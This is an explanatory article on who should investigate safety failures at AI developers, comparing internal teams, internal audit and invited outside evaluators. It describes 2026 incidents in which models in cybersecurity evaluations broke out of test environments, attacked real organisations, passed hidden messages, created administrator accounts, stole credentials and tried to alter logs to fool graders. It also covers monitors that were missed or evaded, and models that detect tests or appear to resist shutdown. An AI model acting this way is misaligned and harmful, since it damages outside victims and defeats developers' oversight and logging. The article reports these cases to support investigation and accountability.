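# Who should investigate safety failures at AI developers, and with what tools

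## What an incident investigation at an AI developer is, and what independence means

An incident investigation at an AI developer is an inquiry into an event in which an AI system, or the process meant to test or contain it, did or allowed something harmful or unauthorised. AI developers are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train large AI models and sell access to them. As after a plane crash or a data theft, somebody has to stop the damage, work out what happened and recommend changes. But the evidence is different, because an AI model at work leaves a written record of nearly everything it did, often including the reasoning before each step. A large developer accumulates hundreds of millions of these records, far more than any team of people could read.

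People in the field disagree about who should investigate incidents: the developer's own staff, outside investigators the developer invites, or auditors or investigators with legal powers. The disagreement intensified in the summer of 2026, after AI models attacked real organisations during safety tests run by developers and their partners.

### How a pre-release evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before a release to learn how dangerous a model could be and what protections it will need. A common form in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the model is given a fictional scenario, is told that a piece of secret information (the "flag") is on another machine in the network,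 and has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it can find.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software to do any of this. The software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and lets the model choose its next step. Engineers call a model working in this loop an agent. A single run can be long; those behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

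The evaluation environment is the set of computers and network connections in which the run takes place. Testers usually intend it to be a sandbox, a machine from which nothing can reach the outside world, but the degree of isolation varies. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could fetch software packages through an internal server called Artifactory, which was online. OpenAI identifies that server as the agents' main way out in its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Irregular, a firm that builds cybersecurity tests, supplied Anthropic with environments that had a live internet connection neither firm knew about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access, according to its *Incident Report*.

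Testers also switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, such as the classifiers that block help with hacking, because a blocked answer shows little about what the model could have done. The test environment then has to contain the model. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

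Each run leaves a transcript, the stored record of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The reasoning, known as the chain of thought, is the nearest thing investigators have to a witness statement, and it can be similarly unreliable because models do not always write down what drives their behaviour. A monitor is a classifier or a second AI model that reads transcripts and flags some for review. Some monitors work live and can block an action, while others check stored transcripts afterwards. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has been extending monitors that examine reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage or data theft. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

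### Who inside a developer could investigate

The team that ran the evaluation is the obvious first choice to investigate an incident, because its members know the prompt, the network rules that applied and what a normal run looks like. But they may also have chosen the prompt and the rules, in which case they would be investigating their own decisions.

A trust-and-safety team has more practice at investigating. Anthropic's is called Safeguards, and *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence among its areas of expertise. The team uses classifiers to catch breaches of the usage rules, summarizes many conversations to find patterns that no single conversation would reveal, and compares its findings with outside reports of abuse. But it usually investigates customers who misuse the product, and an evaluation that goes wrong involves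 no customer. Safeguards also helps test models before release, so it might have to investigate its own work.

Alignment researchers study whether models do what their developers intend, and why they sometimes don't. They can restart a model from the middle of a transcript, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. They can also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Probably nobody else in the company is as well equipped to investigate why a model behaved as it did, though the researchers or their close colleagues may have trained that model. Security engineers routinely reconstruct break-ins and can cut a connection within minutes, but most of their experience is with human intruders.

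An internal audit unit checks a company's other units and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Large banks routinely have one. The nearest equivalents in OpenAI's account of its own governance are the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders that makes recommendations to management, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety practice. OpenAI describes neither as a standing staff of investigators.

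### The tasks of an investigation

Containment comes first, and it is a job for staff who already have access to the systems. In the first hours of 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas through which agents had been passing messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. No outsider could have done this as fast. But containment can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected server earlier that month, the rebuild wiped the message board the agents had made there. Staff had preserved the old server's storage first. Investigators depend on such precautions but seldom get to order them.

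Someone then has to find every case, because the one that raised the alarm may not be the only one. This mostly means knowing where the records are and searching them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents. Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 assessment that this search had missed a set of transcripts, and that a fourth incident came to light only when staff were assembling records for an outside reviewer.

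Establishing what happened means putting events in order, which can require records from more than one organisation. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a worried customer. Three days later, it connected the intrusion to its own agents, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learning that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials as stolen.

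Explaining why an incident happened is harder. A misconfigured network explains how a model reached the internet, but not why the model carried on after seeing signs that its target was real. Answering that means finding the root cause, the condition that, had it been different, would have prevented the incident and others like it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a proposal on 28 July 2026 for how outsiders could investigate such behaviour and what access they would need. The Decoder reported that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data to find root causes. The search can fail even with full access. Anthropic went through its own training data and could not identify a single root cause for its most troubling case.

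Checking the fix is easy to neglect. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July. People who design a fix tend to test it against the failure they already understand, which is a reason to have someone else check it.

The last task is to tell the victims, the partners, other developers who may have the same problem, and the public. The developer is well placed to do this quickly. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified three incidents by the next day, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. An outside body would have needed longer just to agree on terms. But a developer that publishes first also chooses the first description of what went wrong, which raises the question of independence.

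### Independence, and what it is not

Independence is freedom from ties that could bias an investigator, such as pay, employment or a stake in the result. The accounting profession has defined independence in unusual detail because the public relies on auditors who are paid by the companies they audit. IFAC's *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* divides it into two parts. Independence of mind means that no improper influence affects the conclusion. Independence in appearance means that nothing about the circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to suspect such influence. In practice, most disputes are about appearance, because nobody can observe an investigator's state of mind.

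Objectivity is different from independence. The IESBA Code of Ethics requires every accountant to be objective, including one on a company's payroll. Accountants who give assurance to others, such as auditors, must also be independent. By the same reasoning, an engineer at OpenAI can be entirely objective about a failure at OpenAI but cannot be independent of the company. A unit such as internal audit is independent of the team it examines, but not of the developer, which pays its wages.

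Competence is also separate from independence. A retired judge with no ties to the industry would be independent of every AI developer but might be unable to follow a transcript. An investigator with both may still lack access, meaning the right to see records, run models and question staff. Researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face incident without payment. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, on terms that limited them to seven questions and allowed OpenAI to redact their report. Working unpaid did not get them broader terms or remove every tie to AI companies, since METR is funded by donations but does its research partly with model access and usage credits that those companies provide. The security firm CrowdStrike also came from outside OpenAI, but it was working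 for a client, as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

The Code names five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement. Each has a counterpart at an AI developer.

- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the investigator. An employee who owns shares in the developer investigates a failure that could delay a profitable release.
- Self-review is the threat that people will judge their own earlier work, or their colleagues', too kindly. The engineers who configured a sandbox decide whether the configuration was adequate.
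- Advocacy is the threat that someone will promote an employer's or client's position until objectivity suffers. In its July 2026 report on its own incidents, Anthropic included a list of ways in which they differed from OpenAI's, nearly all of them to its credit.
- Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the investigator too sympathetic. An outside evaluator who has worked for months beside the developer's researchers has to say whether they were careless.
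- Intimidation is the threat that pressure, real or perceived, will deter the investigator. An evaluator knows that the developer can refuse it access to the next model.

A threat in this sense is a circumstance, and its presence does not prove bias. The Code requires accountants to identify threats, judge how serious they are, and then remove them, reduce them with safeguards or decline the work. Investigators who face such threats sometimes correct themselves. Anthropic's July list included the claim that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims, and that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. By then it had also signed an agreement for METR to examine the same incidents, so the retraction is weaker evidence of unaided self-correction than it would otherwise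 be.

### When the safety process is what failed

When an evaluation goes wrong, the developer's staff, logs and monitors are part of the incident, unlike in an ordinary case of misuse, where the suspect is an outsider.

The staff are involved because they made decisions during the incident. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the compromised server on 5 July did not realize that agents had been communicating through it. A full inquiry has to examine how these people responded, but they would normally be the ones running it.

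The companies' monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations in question. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed its most serious incident even if they had been running, because the model's written reasoning led them to misclassify a real target as simulated.

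An investigator also has to establish that logs are intact before relying on them. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but agents did obtain credentials for its security monitoring tool. In October METR argued that developers should treat observability tools, the software that records what agents do, as security-critical infrastructure. Even when logs are intact, the absence of a reported incident is weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, and the first two victims the company reached had not detected anything either.

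### The incidents of July to September 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out during an evaluation. Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July. On 4 August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its tests had targeted real people and organisations, and OpenAI disclosed another case that Irregular had found, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation both appeared on 26 August. Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident on 9 September, in the assessment that The Next Web covered in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

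## The case for letting the developer investigate itself

OpenAI and Anthropic both began investigating their own incidents before any invited outsider did, and the outsiders who joined later worked with the access the companies gave them. Supporters of this arrangement can accept that insiders may be biased and still argue that an investigation depends first on speed, knowledge and access. The developer's staff can start sooner, know more about the systems and have more access to them than anyone else. Supporters can also argue that a company can limit the bias by choosing carefully who investigates and who receives the findings.

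### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

An employee can begin investigating within hours, while an outside investigator first has to negotiate terms, wait for accounts on the company's systems and learn how those systems work. Delay prolongs the damage and leads to lost evidence, because companies routinely delete old logs, engineers rebuild servers, and people soon forget why they made a particular choice.

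The developer's employees also start with more knowledge than outside investigators. In *Berkeley Law professor*, a commentary on Anthropic's stock-market listing, Stavros Gadinis (2026) writes that the company understands its technology better than any regulator does. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors have a similar problem because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The developer's researchers work with the newest model every day, while an outsider's methods may have been designed for an older one.

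Some of the evidence is dangerous to share. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Transcripts may contain customers' private conversations or working instructions for a cyberattack. Staff can examine this material within the company's existing security, whereas each outside organisation that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from.

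Insiders can also act on what they find. An engineer who discovers a faulty network rule can correct it the same day and rerun the test, while an outsider can only recommend the change. The engineers who reconstruct a failure then use what they learned to design the next evaluation. If a company hands the whole job to consultants, its own staff may learn much less.

### The blameless postmortem

Software companies have investigated their own failures for years, and many use blameless postmortems. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the steps to prevent a repeat. Google's teams decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers are any loss of data, an emergency intervention by on-call staff, and a failure of monitoring, which usually means a person found the problem by hand. By these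 criteria, the evaluation incidents of 2026 would have required several postmortems. Senior engineers review each draft and check, among other things, that the team kept the key data and looked deeply enough for the root cause.

In a blameless postmortem, investigators assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. They then look for why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal.

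The argument for letting a developer investigate itself is that its engineers may speak more candidly. Kitchen Soap's essay *Learning from Failure at Etsy* describes how the online marketplace asks the engineers closest to a failure for a detailed account of what they did and when, and what they saw, expected and assumed. Only they can supply most of this, and they will hold it back if they expect punishment. The essay describes a cycle in which managers punish an engineer, other engineers stop volunteering details, managers then know less about how people really work, and hidden weaknesses survive to cause the next failure.

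The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June 2026 that there was no need to stop a suspicious evaluation run. An investigator looking for someone to blame would conclude that they should have been more careful, while one conducting a blameless review would ask why the advice seemed reasonable to them. The answer might be a vague alert, an unclear rule about who may stop a run, or a habit of treating strange behaviour in cybersecurity tests as normal, any of which the company can fix. Kitchen Soap argues that this approach does not let engineers off, because they take on much of the work of preventing a repeat.

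The evidence that blamelessness works is thin. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages, but offers no comparison with similar companies that don't use them. Outages are also an easy case, since customers notice when a service stops and nobody gains much by denying it. If an AI model breaks into someone's system, even the victim may not notice, so the developer's staff may have to volunteer that anything happened. And a method that assumes good intentions is poorly suited to the rare case in which somebody deliberately hid a bad result.

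### Choosing among the insiders

The main candidates for investigator inside a developer answer to different people, so different threats to their independence remain, among those the accounting profession recognizes. The reporting lines below are typical, but companies vary.

| Investigator | Usually reports to | Main advantage | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that ran the evaluation | Research managers | Knows the set-up and can start at once | Self-review in its most direct form; self-interest; pressure from managers with a release to deliver |
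| The trust-and-safety team | Senior management | Investigates misuse routinely and has the tools | Familiarity with the colleagues involved; self-review if it helped test the model; self-interest |
| An internal audit function | The board, usually through its audit committee | Neither built nor ran what it examines | Self-interest through pay and shares; familiarity; informal pressure from executives |
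| A board committee with outside lawyers | The full board | Can question the most senior executives | Self-review of the board's own oversight; the lawyers' duty to protect their client |

A company can use more than one internal team to investigate. The evaluation team could write the first timeline, for example, and internal audit could check it. But the people who write the first account also decide which records to save and which questions to ask, so a later reviewer's findings depend partly on their judgement.

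Boards tend to hire outside lawyers when executives' conduct is in question. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review afterwards attributed the crisis partly to a breakdown in trust. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review for the board, and OpenAI published a summary rather than the full report. Outside lawyers can investigate people whom no employee would dare to investigate, but the client decides how much of their findings to publish.

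Lawyers also bring legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal inquiry. The privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, and it belongs to the company, which may waive it against the employee's wishes. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protection is certain. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a law firm hired the security company Mandiant to report on the cause. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for ordinary business reasons anyway. Developers that bring in security experts through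 their lawyers, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, may face the same argument.

### How an internal audit function could work

Internal audit is the option that developers have used least and researchers have worked out in most detail. The proposal goes back to Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), which starts from the Three Lines Model that most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product, and they own its risks. The second line is specialist teams, such as compliance, that support and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line.

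Schuett argues that boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on executives who may tell them only what they want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells it how far to trust that assessment. At an AI developer, the assessment could seriously understate the risks, since the people who evaluate a model during its development are often the people building it, and they have reasons to play down worrying results. Schuett found no public sign that any leading developer had an internal audit function.

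In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues divide internal audits into three levels. Model-level audits check whether tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards such as classifiers are accurate. System-level audits cover the systems around the model, including access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who may approve a release, who can stop one, and whether warnings reach them.

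Model-level work is the most expensive, because it requires scarce AI specialists and its findings go out of date quickly. System-level work can borrow established methods from IT and security auditing. Much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 (failed network isolation, stolen credentials, missing monitoring) was at the system level, so auditors who are not AI researchers could have contributed, though they would have been less useful in explaining the models' behaviour. Governance audits are the cheapest but can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known vulnerability unpatched until hackers exploited it.

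#### Who employs the auditors

Gomez and colleagues compare three staffing models, one of which is an in-house team of employees. Such a team gets to know the company well, can follow up on fixes for years, and works within the company's existing security. But outsiders may not trust the company to assess itself, and people with both AI and audit skills are hard to find. Auditors recruited from the company's technical teams may end up auditing controls they recently designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before auditors examine their former work.

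Under the outsourced model, an external firm supplies most or all of the auditors. The company can set this up quickly, the auditors have experience from auditing elsewhere, and the result looks more independent. But the company has to either send sensitive material outside or restrict what the auditors see. The firm may also have conflicts of interest, particularly if it sells the company consulting or software.

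Co-sourcing combines in-house and outsourced internal audit. An employee serves as chief audit executive and controls the plan, while outside specialists join particular audits. The authors rate it as low-risk on independence, expertise and cost, and medium-risk on security, so they favour it over the other models. Its main drawback is that two organisations have to agree who is responsible for each finding and who checks that the company acts on it. A company can also move between models. The British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

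How much independence co-sourcing adds depends on what the outsiders can check themselves. Gomez and colleagues illustrate co-sourcing with METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. Such a review can expose weak reasoning but would have difficulty detecting false or incomplete answers.

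#### What the auditors may see

The proposal sorts information into four types:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to work. It is the least sensitive, and the authors see little reason to withhold it.
- Procedural information, such as system documentation and evaluation methods, shows whether a control has a sound design. In the wrong hands it could help someone get around the control.
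- Operational information includes interviews and incident records. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether staff follow the procedures.
- Technical information includes logs, code, evaluation results and weights. It is the most sensitive, and audits of models and systems depend on it.

An investigation of an evaluation incident would need all four, because it has to compare what people intended with what the software did. Professional standards distinguish reasonable assurance, a conclusion backed by enough evidence, from limited assurance, a weaker conclusion that auditors give when they could do or see less. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who lack technical access to say plainly that their assurance is limited.

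They suggest tiers of access to reduce the security risk. Generalist auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would examine weights, testing logs and security evidence in a clean room, which has no outside connection and no way to export data. Access could also be limited to a set time or number of queries. OpenAI used limits of this kind when Apollo Research, a safety organisation, examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models for signs of scheming.

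#### How often they work

Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. That is slow for a company whose models and organisation change within months, so Gomez and colleagues suggest reviewing the audit plan at least every quarter and re-auditing an area two to four times a year after a serious incident. Continuous auditing, in which software tests controls automatically, suits logging and access controls, but the software must then be audited too. More frequent audits also take up more of the audited safety teams' time.

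They propose an ad hoc review lasting six to eight weeks for an unexpected incident. That would have been too slow to lead the response in the summer of 2026, because both developers published findings sooner. An internal auditor would be more useful as a second reviewer who checks whether the search was complete and whether the fix works.

Audits before an incident may do as much good as investigations after one. The proposal gives an invented example in which an auditor finds that a company deleted key conversation data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate. The auditor recommends keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. That change is easy to make in advance, but it can't bring back data that has already been deleted. How well the whole scheme would work at an AI developer remains a matter of judgement, because the proposal adapts experience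 from banks and other industries and does not report a trial.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the developer would be reviewing itself, a problem that even internal audit does not fully solve. Schuett concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence internal audit, and that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" indefinitely. He expected regulation to become necessary eventually.

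Defenders reply that a reporting line to the board keeps management from controlling the findings. How much this helps depends on the board. Anthropic created a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect and remove a majority of directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, also shows that Daniela Amodei is the company's president and the chair of its board, and that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An auditor reporting to this board could bypass most executives, but not the president, who chairs it. Directors who act on bad news may also not keep their seats for long. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman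 in 2023 soon left the board.

Career pressure affects employees well below the board, since reporting that a model is unsafe may delay a release their colleagues have worked on for months. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Koch (2026), writing on behalf of people who help AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of letting developers do so. A promise not to blame staff will do little to encourage reporting if they expect managers to break it.

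Protected reporting channels are meant to help staff raise safety concerns. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, through an outside platform, and it promises not to retaliate. Staff at outside evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel, which could matter when a testing partner is involved. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the published reporting policy covers only breaches of those rules and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. Someone worried about a badly isolated test environment would therefore first have to work out whether it broke the scaling policy. Schuett suggests making internal audit the contact point instead. Internal audit is independent of management and can report directly to the board,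 and because it is inside the company, employees can show it sensitive technical material without leaking it.

Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer. A good postmortem records what people assumed and what they missed, which a plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote. Even if managers promise not to punish an engineer, they cannot promise that a court will never order the company to hand over the document. Staff who understand this may write less or talk instead. Legal privilege can restore some candour, but disclosing a privileged document can forfeit the protection, so the account becomes harder to share with other developers who have the same problem. Some companies therefore run an ordinary technical inquiry whose results they can share and a separate confidential one for their lawyers, though the engineers who write the technical report still know that it may end up in court.

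Gadinis writes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the failure well before outsiders did, and companies often chose to suppress it. His examples are all scandals, so they cannot show how often companies disclose problems promptly. But they suggest that insiders can be good at discovering failures and bad at reporting them. If so, self-investigation needs a way to check that companies disclose what they find more than it needs better investigators.

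Later outside review could provide one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, although a Risk Report is a general assessment, not an investigation of a particular incident. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for board reviews. Expecting an outside review can improve an internal inquiry before the reviewer has seen anything, as it did when Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for METR.

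## The case for outside investigators invited by the developer

A developer can also ask people it does not employ to investigate. METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research favour this, though all three have an interest in the idea because they supply people for such work. They argue that outsiders have less at stake in the answer and can compare developers. Because the developer chooses whom to invite, it can give a team it trusts early access, even before anything has gone wrong.

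Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that scientists outside the companies would be harmed by a catastrophic loss of control over AI but stand to gain much less than employees from faster development. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) In an incident investigation, this difference matters most when an honest answer would delay a release. An evaluation organisation's incentives fall somewhere between an employee's and an academic's, because it may want the developer to invite it back.

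Outside investigators can also compare developers. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and access to their most capable internal models. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls the project the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Competitors would struggle to study one another this way because, as Cotra notes, sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult.

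Comparing incidents across companies can also change what an investigator concludes about their cause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of Meta's models reached the internet through a misconfigured evaluation environment and broke into another company's systems, much as Anthropic's models had. An investigator who had seen both cases would ask how the whole industry builds these tests, whereas either case alone might look like one engineer's mistake.

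Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than an outside group feasibly could. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, requires skills that aren't needed to build models. An outside organisation can gather specialists and spread their work over several developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them.

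### Three kinds of outsider

Security forensics firms such as CrowdStrike and Mandiant use logs to work out which machines an intruder reached, in what order and with whose credentials. This works even when the intruder is an AI model. Hugging Face's forensic analysis of the July break-in counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. But a list of actions does not explain why a model took them, and few forensic specialists have experience of how training shapes a model's behaviour.

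Model evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, have experience reading chains of thought and designing experiments on models, so most proposals for outside investigation are written with them in mind. They depend on developers for access to the models they study.

Academics and civil society groups usually have the fewest ties to developers and the least access, but they can do some work without an invitation. Transluce, an AI research lab, publishes investigations based on traces that agents leave on the public internet. One report listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, from October 2026 and written by volunteers, concerns agents that seemed to be searching archives of historical newspapers. The volunteers could not tell which model was responsible or who was running it. The model's developer could probably have answered both questions from its logs.

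### What METR wants an investigation to answer

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents like the one at Hugging Face and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the central questions are what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

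The table pairs METR's questions with the access that would help answer them. These pairings are inferences from what each kind of evidence can show.

| Subject | Question | Most useful access |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active? | Complete transcripts; the evaluation environment; interviews with the staff who set it up |
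| Behaviour | How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident? | Complete transcripts, including the chain of thought |
| Behaviour | Did the agent try to deceive people, or collude with other copies of the model? | Transcripts of every run involved; interviews about what staff saw at the time |
| Behaviour | Would it have done something worse in other circumstances? | Running the models in similar situations and changing the details |
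| Root cause | Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Searches of training data; retraining with parts removed |
| Root cause | Did the behaviour emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | Running earlier saved versions of the model; searches of training data |
| Root cause | Would the planned countermeasures deal with the cause? | Running the corrected model; staff interviews; retraining with parts removed |

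Investigators need complete transcripts because an extract can leave out the step that matters. When METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI, they had to ask how the company had put together the datasets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Interviews cover what transcripts don't record, such as why an engineer believed a network was closed.

A transcript shows what a model did once, but to learn why, investigators need to run the model again with something changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a model that appeared to resist being shut down because it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or obey the instruction to allow shutdown. The resistance disappeared once the researchers told it which had priority. In another case, the only tool that the model Gemini 3 Pro was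 allowed to use stopped working properly, and the model broke that restriction, which looked like deliberate deception. It stopped breaking the restriction when its instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

An investigator with only the original transcripts could easily have called both models deceptive. That mistake would matter, because *Why did my model do that* points out that a scheming model and a confused one need very different fixes. The same kind of experiment can also strengthen the case against a model, if the model keeps misbehaving after researchers remove every plausible source of confusion.

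The behaviour may have originated in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. If the scoring system often rewarded stolen answers, the model may have learned to steal them. METR wants investigators to be able to run prompt-based classifiers over the training data, which means giving a language model a written description of the behaviour and having it pick out matching records. Investigators could then count how often similar incidents occurred in training.

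A high count would suggest a cause but not establish it. To test the cause, METR proposes ablation tests, in which researchers remove specific parts of the training data and study how the resulting model behaves. If a model trained without the suspect tasks no longer breaks into other systems, those tasks probably contributed. This is the most direct test of a cause in training, but probably also the most expensive, because it requires training a model again. METR lists it as useful for especially thorough investigations.

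METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, reports on a narrower investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The investigators could not query the model involved, for example, so they could not run the experiments recommended in the July proposal.

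### Letting evaluators in before an incident

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The models responsible included a research prototype that OpenAI had not released.

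Apollo gives three reasons why final tests are not enough. First, some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use. Third, models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a model capable of deception could behave well in the test and differently afterwards, as Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May.

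Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access equivalent to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, have developed the idea in more detail. They want evaluators to have the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. A developer could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. The evaluators would work continuously, and a serious incident would prompt a targeted investigation.

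METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a replica of its systems for outsiders to test remotely, but the outsiders would find it hard to check that the replica matched the original, especially since the original constantly changes.

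For incident investigations, the main benefit of embedding outside evaluators is a faster start. An embedded evaluator already has an account, a signed agreement and some knowledge of the logs, so much of the setup that would delay other outsiders is done before the incident. During earlier assessments, the evaluator may also have found permissions problems that would otherwise hold up an investigation.

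Embedding also partly addresses the worry that secrets will leak, because evaluators who work in the developer's offices on its computers need not take the most sensitive material away. Outside organisations have their own security problems. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluators will still overhear things, and staff may tell them more than management intended. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on certain senior bank examiners in the United States. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

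### Evidence before auditing

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with agreed rules. On 25 September 2026 Cotra argued that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was therefore premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. The companies' public claims about safety are mostly too general for anyone to confirm or refute.

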